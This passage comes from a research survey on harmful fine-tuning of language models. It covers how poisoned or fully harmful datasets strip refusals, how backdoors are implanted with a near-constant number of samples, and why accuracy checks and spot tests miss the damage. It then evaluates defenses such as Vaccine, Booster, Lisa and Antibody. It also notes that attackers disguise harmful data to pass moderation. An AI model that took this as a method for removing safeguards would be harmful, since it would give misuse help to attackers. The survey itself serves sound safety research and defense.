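An attack's strength depends on more than the number of exposures. Showing 100 examples 20 times teaches less variety than showing 2,000 different examples once, and a higher learning rate increases the effect of each exposure. Repetition still has a clear effect. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 malicious examples to make models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. In models of 3 and 11 billion parameters, most of the change came after three to six epochs, or 300 to 600 exposures.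 The paper therefore suggests stopping training early as a possible defense.

### How harm grows with the ratio

Nguyen and colleagues mixed harmful examples with school mathematics problems in their service test, which gives the clearest recent figures for undefended models. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B with ordinary safety training, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful count | Harmful score | Task accuracy (%) |
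|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.05 | 12.23 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 10.68 | 11.83 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 15.59 | 11.43 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 19.06 | 10.90 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 27.85 | 10.53 |

The first 50 harmful examples raised the harmful score by 8.6 points, and each further 50 raised it by between 3.5 and 4.9. The score was still rising at p = 0.25, so these runs do not show where it would level off.

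The benign task affected the harmful score nearly as much as the ratio did. With p fixed at 0.2, Llama 2 7B scored 23.94 after training on mathematics, 34.57 after news classification and 36.29 after film reviews. The range was wider for Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, from 14.54 for mathematics to 33.86 for film reviews.

Answer length may be the reason. The harmful ratio p is a share of examples, but the loss adds up over tokens. A film review's label is one word, while answers in the first release of BeaverTails average 61 words. If a dataset combines 200 harmful answers of that length with 800 one-word labels, the harmful answers make up about 94 percent of the words the model is trained to produce, even though p is 0.2. Worked solutions to mathematics problems are much longer than labels, so they dilute the harmful text more. The results fit this account, but the tasks also differ in other ways,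 and a proper test would vary answer length within one task.

An earlier experiment produced higher scores that rose less as the harmful ratio increased. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, which proposes a filter for mixed data, Choi, Du and Li (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 3,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails for four epochs. As the harmful ratio rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of the model's answers that were harmful rose from 35.2 to 40.9 percent. The benign part of this dataset consisted of harmless answers from a safety dataset rather than mathematics problems, a difference that matters a great deal at p = 0.

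### Why task accuracy hides the damage

Nguyen and colleagues found that raising the harmful share of the training data from zero to 25 percent lowered task accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, or 17 fewer correct answers on a test of 1,000 problems. Some of the loss may be because the model had only 750 mathematics problems to learn from instead of 1,000. Choi and colleagues saw even less change. Their helpfulness score, which compares a model's answers with reference answers (higher is better), was 0.511 with benign data alone and 0.504 at a harmful ratio of 0.3.

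Task accuracy stays intact because it depends on the benign part of the mixed loss. The test questions resemble the benign examples, which the model has learned well. None of the questions is a harmful request that the model would once have refused, so even repeated testing would not show a customer or provider that the refusals are gone.

Testing a few prompts by hand can also make an unsafe model look safe. At p = 0.05, the fine-tuned model in the table gave harmful answers to 10.68 percent of harmful prompts. If someone tried five such prompts, and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 57 percent chance that all five answers were harmless. At p = 0.25, the chance would still be 20 percent. Inspecting the dataset is not fully reliable either, because attackers can disguise harmful data to get it past moderation.

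### Whether the ratio or the number of examples matters

Nguyen and colleagues kept the dataset at 1,000 examples, so the proportion and the number of harmful examples rose together. Their results therefore cannot show which of the two caused the loss of refusals. The distinction matters to a provider whose customers upload large datasets, since 100 harmful examples are 10 percent of a dataset of 1,000 but only 0.1 percent of a dataset of 100,000.

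In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of malicious samples or their share of the data matters more for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger is present. In pretraining, 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were too few. The same 250 documents worked even though the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and they made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens.

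They then repeated the test in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service.

The mixed loss helps explain this. Training on N examples for E epochs in batches of b examples takes NE/b steps, and harmful examples contribute a share p of each step on average. Over the whole run, their combined weight is proportional to

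η × p × NE/b = η × (pN) × E/b

If the harmful count pN is fixed, the harmful examples have the same total weight in training whatever the size of the dataset. Suppose there are 100 harmful examples, the batch size is 32 and training lasts one epoch. A dataset of 1,000 takes about 31 steps, with an average of 3.2 harmful examples in each. A dataset of 100,000 takes 3,125 steps, and only about 100 of them include a harmful example. In both cases the model trains on 100 harmful examples, each with the same weight in its batch.

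This calculation assumes that benign steps don't undo what the model learned from harmful examples and that the gradients stay about the same size. Modern optimizers also rescale their steps, so the calculation is only a rough guide. In a separate pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They also found that attacks needed more malicious examples when the examples were packed into a few batches, and suggested that a model may need a certain number of successive updates to learn the behavior.

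Some of this should also apply to harmful fine-tuning without a trigger. An ordinary mathematics problem contains neither a trigger nor a harmful request, so training on it does not directly teach the model to change its response to either. However, the fine-tuning datasets in the backdoor experiment also included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every malicious example, and the model could learn both behaviors by using the trigger to tell the requests apart. Without a trigger, refusals and harmful answers would train the model toward opposite responses to the same kind of request. The backdoor results therefore make it plausible, but do not establish, that the number of harmful examples needed stays nearly constant when they are mixed with unrelated tasks. They provide little evidence about mixtures that also contain refusals.

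Whether the number or the ratio of harmful examples determines exposure also depends on the provider's training policy. If every customer gets the same number of epochs, a larger dataset means a longer run, and the number matters. If every customer gets the same number of steps, adding benign data displaces harmful data, so the ratio matters and a large benign majority offers real protection. For example, a run of 500 steps with 20 examples per step presents 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are harmful at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.001.

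Larger models may need fewer harmful examples to be compromised. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were generally more susceptible to poisoning, although Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. Higher harmful ratios generally did more damage, and the paper found no strong evidence that the effect of size weakened at low ratios. Similarly, in the 2023 experiment with 100 malicious examples, a model with 3 billion parameters had more than twice the error rate of one with 770 million.

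Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that about the same number of documents was enough at every model size. Their larger models had also trained on more clean data, and the researchers suggest this may slightly weaken an attack and so offset the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples. Most experiments in this section used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the general trend holds, their results could understate the risk to larger models, but Gemma 2 is an exception, so it is unsafe to extrapolate from one model family to another.

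### Benign data alone

When p = 0, the mixed loss has no harmful term, and Huang and colleagues treat this as a special case of the same threat model. Refusals can still weaken over many steps if the benign gradient points even slightly against the refusal gradient.

How much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals varies with the task and the model. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on three harmless tasks. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 23.4 percent after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4 percent after database queries and 3.3 percent after school mathematics. Gemma 1.1 7B, which started at 1.8 percent, stayed below 3 percent on all three.

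Longer training on harmless data weakens refusals further. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 7,500 mathematics problems, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 7.6 percent after 5 epochs and 14.5 percent after 20. Training on database queries raised it to 28.5 and 45.0 percent. These are serious failures for harmless data, but each example has a small effect. Twenty epochs of mathematics showed the model about 150,000 examples, counting repeats, whereas 100 harmful pairs shown five times each, or 500 examples, raised the same model's rate to 95.5 percent.

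Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why some harmless data does more damage than the rest. They scored answers to harmful prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Training on ordinary instruction data raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B only from 1.01 to 1.13. Harmless examples that the model had initially tended to refuse raised it to 2.82, and openly harmful data raised it to 4.64. In their view, both of these latter kinds of data teach the model to answer where it would have refused, and learning to do so on harmless prompts can carry over to harmful ones. This fits the finding about first tokens, since in both cases training replaces the opening of a refusal with the opening of an answer.

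The p = 0 run is also the right baseline for judging what the harmful examples contributed. Against that baseline, the harmful examples account for nearly all of the damage in Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics runs at p = 0.25. Choi and colleagues' dataset with a harmful ratio of 0.3 gave a score of 40.9, and training on the same dataset without the examples labeled harmful still gave 32.0.

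## Fully malicious datasets: what changes when every example is harmful

If every example in the dataset is harmful, the benign term drops out of the mixed loss and the model trains on the harmful loss alone. The earlier approximation for one small step of plain gradient descent then reduces to

ΔL_H ≈ −η‖g_H‖²

where η is the learning rate and g_H the gradient of the harmful loss, as before. The change is negative unless the gradient is zero, so each small step makes harmful answers like those in the dataset more likely. With p = 1, there is no benign gradient to oppose this.

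Removing the benign examples does not make each harmful example more powerful. If the benign data neither helps nor hinders, 100 harmful examples have the same total weight in training with or without it. Training on harmful data alone is shorter and costs less, but the greater danger is that whoever holds the weights controls training and can add more harmful examples and repeat them as often as necessary.

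A fully malicious dataset has no benign examples, so there is no stated task and no task accuracy to report. Someone who holds the weights also doesn't need to disguise the data, whereas a customer of a fine-tuning service has to make harmful examples look harmless to pass the provider's filter, which restricts what the examples can contain.

The harmful ratio is of little use for comparing these attacks because it is 1 whether the dataset has ten examples or ten thousand. It is more informative to compare their attack budgets, which consist of the number of distinct harmful examples, the number of training steps, the learning rate and the number of attempts.

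### Harmful data and film reviews

When Huang and colleagues compared training on purely harmful data with training on SST2 film reviews, they also tracked the harmful score. It rose substantially with the number of steps on harmful data and changed little with the number of steps on film reviews. (The survey's text gives a harmful ratio of 0.1 for this experiment, but its caption and discussion both describe the datasets as pure.)

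Training on the film reviews slightly raised the model's loss on the harmful examples, which means the gradients of the two tasks were slightly opposed. An attacker who leaves out the reviews therefore makes the harmful examples only slightly easier for the model to learn.

### General capability as the remaining limit

An attacker who trains too aggressively can still damage the model's other abilities. Each training step changes weights that mathematics, programming and general knowledge also depend on. In a mixed dataset, the benign examples may limit some of these changes. When every example is harmful, the training objective doesn't penalize losing an ability that the harmful answers don't use.

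The attacker can reduce this damage by training for fewer steps, lowering the learning rate or adding some ordinary data. The 2023 attack on Llama 2-Chat 13B lowered the model's average score across six benchmarks by less than one point, so severe damage is avoidable. The test of a defense is whether an attacker who tries many settings can remove the refusals while leaving the rest of the model mostly intact.

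Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run that search. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have had only pretraining. Others had been trained further to follow instructions, and five were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each model. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless text to represent accidental damage, and one manipulates its internal representations while it answers, without changing the weights. Three of the six harmful fine-tuning attacks are the covert methods, which they reran with wholly harmful data instead of the original 2 percent.

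Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples. An optimization program chose the settings for each of the 40 trials based on earlier results. The learning rate could vary by a factor of 1,000, and the maximum number of steps ranged from 16 to 1,024. The search excluded the attack on internal representations because each run took seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

The program searched for the settings with the highest StrongREJECT score, a measure of harmfulness, and the researchers applied the 10 percent cap on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy only afterward. The cap is relative, so a model that began at 59 percent had to retain at least 53.1 percent. Because the search didn't account for capability, some trials may have tested settings that the cap later ruled out. An attacker who searched for harmfulness and capability together might get better results.

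### What the search found

All 21 models, including the defended ones, had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90.

Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused about 10 percent of harmful requests, and the judge rated its answers 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Together these figures give the reported average score of 0.85. The attacked models therefore complied with most harmful requests, and their answers were generally specific and coherent.

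The score depends on the judge, however. When Hossain and colleagues replaced it with a smaller model trained to predict StrongREJECT scores, the same average for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Both versions assess how specific and convincing an answer is, but neither establishes that a recipe would work or that malicious code would run.

Elaborate attacks had only a small advantage over simple ones. The most effective attack averaged 0.84 across the models, while ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed every weight and 0.81 with LoRA. Two of the three attacks adapted from covert mixing did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because elaborate attacks are useful partly for getting the most from a few hidden examples, which an attacker with only harmful data doesn't need to do.

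More data did not help much either. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best LoRA attacks scored around 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and around 0.70 with 3,000, and the loss of capability was similar.

The two larger models tested were no safer than their smaller versions. With LoRA and 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B. Hossain and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and the tests used 30 trials instead of 40. The results show that size alone doesn't prevent the attack, but two larger models are too few to establish that vulnerability grows with size.

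Small models can look more resistant than they are. Qwen3 0.6B Base scored 0.76 on average under the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3 8B Base, although the two refused at similar rates (12 and 10 percent). The small model's answers were less specific and less convincing, so its lower score mostly reflects its limited ability.

Some of the models were also fairly unsafe to begin with. Mistral 7B Instruct ended with a worst-case score of 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before any attack. The attack succeeded, but the final score alone overstates its effect.

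### Why the capability limit is necessary

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the cap and selected the full fine-tuning run of Qwen3 8B with the highest StrongREJECT score regardless of capability, the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59 to 18 percent. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10 percent.

Even the StrongREJECT score does not reliably reveal such a loss, because a judge can rate an answer specific and convincing when its content is wrong.

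The 10 percent cap is a convention. When the researchers relaxed it to 20 percent, they found more harmful versions of several models, with especially large increases for Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B. An attacker who wants abusive messages might accept a loss of up to 20 percent, but one who wants help with a long technical project might not.

The MMLU-Pro scores behind the cap are also somewhat noisy. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions per model, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a model that scores 59 percent. That model is allowed to drop 5.9 points, so the noise is tolerable. But a weak model that starts at 20 percent is allowed to drop only 2 points, so chance could easily decide whether a trial passes.

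MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for many abilities but not all. When scores on it fell by at least 10 percent, scores on benchmarks of mathematics, conversation, instruction following and one kind of coding also fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases. Changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, were uncorrelated with changes on MMLU-Pro. Whether a model passes the cap therefore doesn't show whether it has kept its ability in biology. For the most serious misuse, evaluators need to test the relevant skill directly.

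### Removing refusals and teaching dangerous skills

The attacks in TamperBench are designed to remove refusals, which gives an attacker access to what the model can already do. Sixty-four question-answer pairs are enough to change whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but they can't contain much virology. A model that lacked the knowledge to help with a dangerous project before the attack will still lack it afterward, even if it no longer refuses.

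A more ambitious attacker would also train the model to be better at the dangerous task, which takes more data, expertise and computing power. The harmful ratio p does not describe this kind of attack well. For example, an exercise in finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol contains nothing overtly harmful, so a dataset made entirely of such exercises would have p = 0, but it could still make the model more useful to someone trying to produce a pathogen.

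In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied both kinds of attack on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company was preparing to release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. By contrast, the attack on the smaller model in *Badllama 3* cost less than a dollar.

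They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with slightly adjusted training settings it kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A developer's own training methods can therefore remove refusals without the severe loss of capability seen in the Qwen3 8B example.

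They then tried to raise the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while working on specialist questions, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden piece of text.

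### How capable the attacked model became

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, so that its safety training would not lower its scores. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

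The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed on the four internal biology evaluations.

| Evaluation | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | Within noise of all three |
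| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished laboratory protocols) | Worse | Better than all three |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Refusals can hide much of a model's capability. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it passed the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the removal of refusals and the use of the browser. On the protocol-debugging tests, which depended more on skill than on willingness to answer, the model still scored below the experts, even after training aimed at that weakness.

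The cybersecurity results were similar. The original model had never refused on these evaluations, so training had no refusals to remove. Extra training appeared to improve performance on professional-level challenges slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. The further-trained model scored below o3 on every evaluation that distinguished between the models. No model succeeded without hints in simulated networks that required a series of steps to attack.

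Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. These are general weaknesses in long tasks, for which gpt-oss had already received extensive training before release. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions and several ways of using more computing power at answer time, but no method added more than four percentage points.

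This evidence supports treating refusal removal and capability training as separate threats with very different costs. Refusals disappeared almost completely, while a well-funded attempt to add skill produced modest gains in biology and little improvement in cybersecurity. However, the evidence comes from a single model that had already received much of the training an attacker might want to add. A less thoroughly trained model might improve more.

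### How far the OpenAI result extends

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with the released versions of three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Because they did not maliciously fine-tune the other models too, they underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the alternatives, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little risk.

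It does not support the claim about absolute capability, which depends on how close the researchers came to the strongest possible attack. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and incomplete, and that a more elaborate system might have performed better than the simple tools they used. Any such study finds the worst outcome its own methods can produce, which may be less severe than the worst possible.

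They also did not test whether an attacker could restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, though they offer indirect evidence that this might not bring quick gains. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss, yet gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. This comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if an attacker added material that the model had never encountered, because the two models differ in other ways and halving some datasets is a mild intervention.

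Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss against the models available in mid-2025, so their conclusion may not hold for later models, which need their own tests. They warned that even small open-weight models could reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Tests before release in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran such a test on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It released Inkling on July 15, 2026, under a license that permits modification (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, testing by four outside organizations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

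The Hugging Face page for *Inkling-NVFP4*, one version of Thinking Machines Lab's model, says the company used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate hidden capability in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber domains. Suppressing refusals measures what the model can already do for an attacker, but not what further specialist training could add, which OpenAI also tried to estimate in its study.

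Both companies weighed how much difference a release would make, given the open-weight models already available. This is sensible for a single decision, since an attacker who cannot get one model can download another of similar ability. It is less reassuring over a series of releases, because if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total becomes large. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk too.

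A test is also more useful before a model's weights are published, because a developer that finds a serious problem can still withhold them. Thinking Machines Lab announced in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026) that it would first offer its next model with closed weights through its own fine-tuning service, and would publish the weights after outside safety testing.

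## Defenses designed for mixed datasets

A developer that offers a model only through its own fine-tuning service can strengthen refusals before any customer's data arrives, change the customer's training run, or repair the model afterward. Defending the model before fine-tuning adds work only once, whereas the other two approaches add work to every job. However, a developer that waits can examine the uploaded data instead of guessing what harmful data will look like.

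The defenses in this section all assume that the uploaded dataset mixes harmful and benign examples. They try to weaken the harmful term of the loss while leaving the benign term strong enough for the model to learn the customer's task.

### Before fine-tuning: Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine (2024) starts from embedding drift, the change during fine-tuning in how the model internally represents its safety-training examples. If drift is what breaks refusals, a model that has practiced refusing under drift should hold out longer. Vaccine therefore disturbs the embeddings during safety training:

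min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f_ε(θ) ]

Here f_ε(θ) is the loss on refusals after adding a disturbance ε to the embeddings. The inner maximization looks for the disturbance, no larger than ρ, that damages the refusals most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway. Finding the exact worst case would be expensive, so Vaccine uses an approximation:

ε* = ρ ∇ₑf(θ) / ‖∇ₑf(θ)‖

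The disturbance moves the embeddings a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Each training step computes two gradients, one to find the disturbance and one to train the model under it. The only data required are harmful prompts paired with refusals.

Booster, from the same research group, also uses harmful answers. In the paper that introduced it, Huang and colleagues simulate one step of an attack during safety training and penalize the progress that step makes:

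min over θ of f(θ) + λ [ h(θ) − h(θ − α ∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖) ]

The first term, f(θ), is the loss on refusals, as in ordinary safety training. The second, h(θ), is the model's current loss on a set of harmful answers. The vector ∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖ has length 1 and points in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest. Subtracting α times that vector moves the weights a distance α toward harmful compliance, so the last term is the harmful loss after one simulated step of the attack. The bracket is how much that step lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets the weight of this drop in the training objective. The defaults are λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

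Suppose the harmful loss is 1.70 and the simulated step lowers it to 1.50. The bracketed term is then 0.20, which adds 1.0 to the objective. If safety training then finds weights from which the same step lowers the loss from 1.70 only to 1.66, the penalty falls to 0.2.

For a small α, the bracket is approximately α‖∇h(θ)‖, so Booster favors weights where the harmful gradient is small. As the previous section showed, the first small step of purely harmful training lowers the harmful loss by about η‖g_H‖², so halving the gradient cuts the attacker's initial progress to a quarter. This formula covers only one step, and the harmful gradient can grow again as fine-tuning moves the weights further.

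The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which take a very large amount of computation for a large model. Huang and colleagues leave them out, so each step needs three ordinary gradient computations. Safety training for Llama 2 7B took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

Booster slows a model's learning of harmful answers without trying to make the harmful loss high. In the Booster experiment, ordinary safety training raised that loss from 1.58 to 3.92, whereas Booster raised it only to 1.74. The Booster model therefore initially gave harmful answers a higher probability than the model with ordinary safety training did, but it learned them more slowly. The researchers had first tried raising the harmful loss directly, but training became unstable and the model ended up repeating a single word in response to any prompt.

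The main test used Llama 2 7B and uploads of 1,000 examples, with film reviews as the benign part. The table gives the harmful scores after 20 epochs. "Undefended" means ordinary safety training followed by ordinary fine-tuning, and Lisa is a defense that acts during fine-tuning.

| Harmful ratio | Undefended | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.05 | 21.90 | 12.10 | 14.50 | 4.80 |
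| 0.10 | 33.70 | 28.30 | 23.70 | 8.30 |
| 0.15 | 49.30 | 44.10 | 31.20 | 14.20 |
| 0.20 | 61.70 | 55.20 | 39.10 | 25.50 |

Task accuracy at p = 0.2 was between 92 and 94 percent in every case, so none of the defenses prevented the model from learning to label reviews. Booster gave the best protection, but its harmful score still rose fivefold from p = 0.05 to p = 0.2. Huang and colleagues call this a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses.

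Booster's harmful score also depended on the size of the upload. With p fixed at 0.1, the score rose from 8.30 to 50.90 when the upload grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples. The larger upload contained 250 harmful examples instead of 100, and training on it for 20 epochs took two and a half times as many steps. A provider that relied on Booster would therefore need to limit the length of training as well as the harmful ratio.

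Booster is also sensitive to its settings. At p = 0.1, the harmful score was 5.20 with λ = 20 and 77.20 with λ = 100, probably because such a large penalty keeps the model from learning refusals properly. The simulated attack needs few harmful examples, though. Using 50 gave a score of 5.10, while using 20 gave 54.00.

*Antibody* later tested Booster and Vaccine on different data. It reports that the datasets in earlier work overlapped between safety training, attack and evaluation, which could make a defense look better than it is, so it uses three separate sets. On film reviews at p = 0.2, Booster had a harmful score of 14.31, compared with 36.29 for the undefended model, so it kept most of its advantage. Vaccine scored 44.16, worse than no defense. The overlap may not explain Vaccine's reversal, because the two papers also used different test prompts and batch sizes. Those differences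 also make it unsafe to compare harmful scores across the two papers.

### During fine-tuning: alternating with refusals

Lisa (2024) mixes safety training into the customer's job. The provider trains on refusals for some steps, then on the customer's data, then on refusals again. Left alone, each phase could undo much of what the other had taught. Lisa limits this with a proximal term, a penalty on the distance the weights travel from where the previous phase ended:

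L(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ_prev‖²

L is the loss on whichever dataset is in use, θ_prev the weights at the end of the previous phase, and μ the strength of the penalty.

In the *Antibody* experiments with school mathematics as the benign task, Lisa's harmful score rose from 3.05 at p = 0.05 to 8.16 at p = 0.25, while the undefended score rose from 10.68 to 27.85. Lisa's restraint also slowed the learning of mathematics, and task accuracy at p = 0.25 was 9.20 percent, compared with 10.53 percent without the defense. Lisa was much weaker on film reviews, with a harmful score of 22.94 at p = 0.2.

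Lisa does not distinguish harmful examples from benign ones, so the harmful examples keep their full influence whenever the model trains on the customer's data. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* argues that the provider would need more refusal data as the harmful ratio rises, but the provider doesn't know the ratio.

### During fine-tuning: giving harmful examples less weight

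Antibody acts in two stages. Its safety training minimizes

L_align + λₜ L_sharp + λᵣ L_refusal

where L_align is the usual loss on refusals. The flatness term, L_sharp, is the current harmful loss minus the lowest harmful loss within a small distance of the current weights. In practice, Antibody estimates that lowest value by taking one normalized step down the harmful gradient, which gives the same bracket as in Booster's formula. The difference is that λₜ changes during training. It is zero when the ordinary refusal gradient already flattens the harmful loss fast enough, and otherwise just large enough to make up the shortfall. The last term, L_refusal, trains the model to refuse even after a simulated harmful step.

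In the second stage, the provider compares two probabilities for each example in the customer's data: the probability of the answer the customer supplied, yᵢ, and that of a stock refusal, yᵣ. The example's score is

rᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P(yᵣ | xᵢ) ]

A safety-trained model should find a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, which makes the score negative. For a mathematics problem, the worked solution should be more likely than a refusal, particularly once the model has begun to learn the task. A softmax function then turns the scores in each batch into positive weights that add up to 1:

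wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favor high scores, and Antibody sets it to 1.

In a batch of ten examples, two of them harmful, ordinary fine-tuning gives each example a weight of 0.1, so the harmful ones have 20 percent of the total. Suppose each benign example scores 2, meaning its answer is about 7.4 times as likely as a refusal under the model, and each harmful example scores −2, meaning a refusal is about 7.4 times as likely as its answer. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39 and 0.135, and their sum over the batch is 59.4.

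| | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 8 benign examples | 0.100 | 0.124 |
| Each of the 2 harmful examples | 0.100 | 0.0023 |
| Both harmful examples together | 0.200 | 0.0046 |

The harmful share of the weight drops from 20 percent to less than half a percent, without the provider choosing a cutoff or deleting anything. The method depends on the model remaining more likely to refuse than to give harmful answers. If the model starts to learn the harmful answers, their scores rise, they get more weight, and the model learns them faster. The L_refusal term is meant to prevent this.

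In the mathematics test, Antibody's harmful score stayed between 0.95 and 1.29 as p rose from 0 to 0.25. Task accuracy was 14 to 16 percent, compared with 11 to 12 percent for the undefended model. Huang and colleagues saw a similar gain with Booster and suggested that models overfit during ordinary safety training and become inclined to refuse harmless requests.

The results were worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where Antibody scored 24.18 and Lisa 11.44. Possible reasons include that those runs lasted 100 epochs instead of 20 and that general instructions have more varied answers than mathematics problems. Antibody also fails at high learning rates, although a provider can avoid those.

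Some of Antibody's success may come simply from defending at both stages. When *Antibody* combined Booster's safety training with Lisa's fine-tuning, the harmful score on mathematics was 1.29, compared with 1.24 for Antibody. With Google's Gemma 2 9B and film reviews, the combination did better, scoring 4.10 to Antibody's 11.30.

### Weights across the whole upload

Antibody compares each example only with the others in its batch. The Bayesian Data Scheduler, the method that *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* proposes, compares it with the entire upload. It also trains on the customer's data and on refusals at the same time, minimizing

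Σ ℓ(refusal examples) + Σᵢ σᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the customer's example i and σᵢ is its weight. The weights are a softmax of adjustable numbers wᵢ, one for each example, and the method learns them along with the model. Leaving out some secondary terms, each update changes wᵢ in proportion to

−σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss over the upload. An example gains weight if its loss is below that average and loses weight if its loss is above. Harmful answers conflict with the refusals the model is learning alongside them, so their loss tends to stay high and their weight shrinks. The "Bayesian" part is that the method treats the weights as uncertain and adds random noise to the updates, so that the final values are a sample from the range of plausible ones.

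The method requires neither harmful examples of its own nor advance knowledge of the attack. On film reviews, its harmful score stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 for p from 0 to 0.2. The score remained below 2 with only 100 refusal examples, and it barely changed as the upload size varied from 500 to 2,000 examples.

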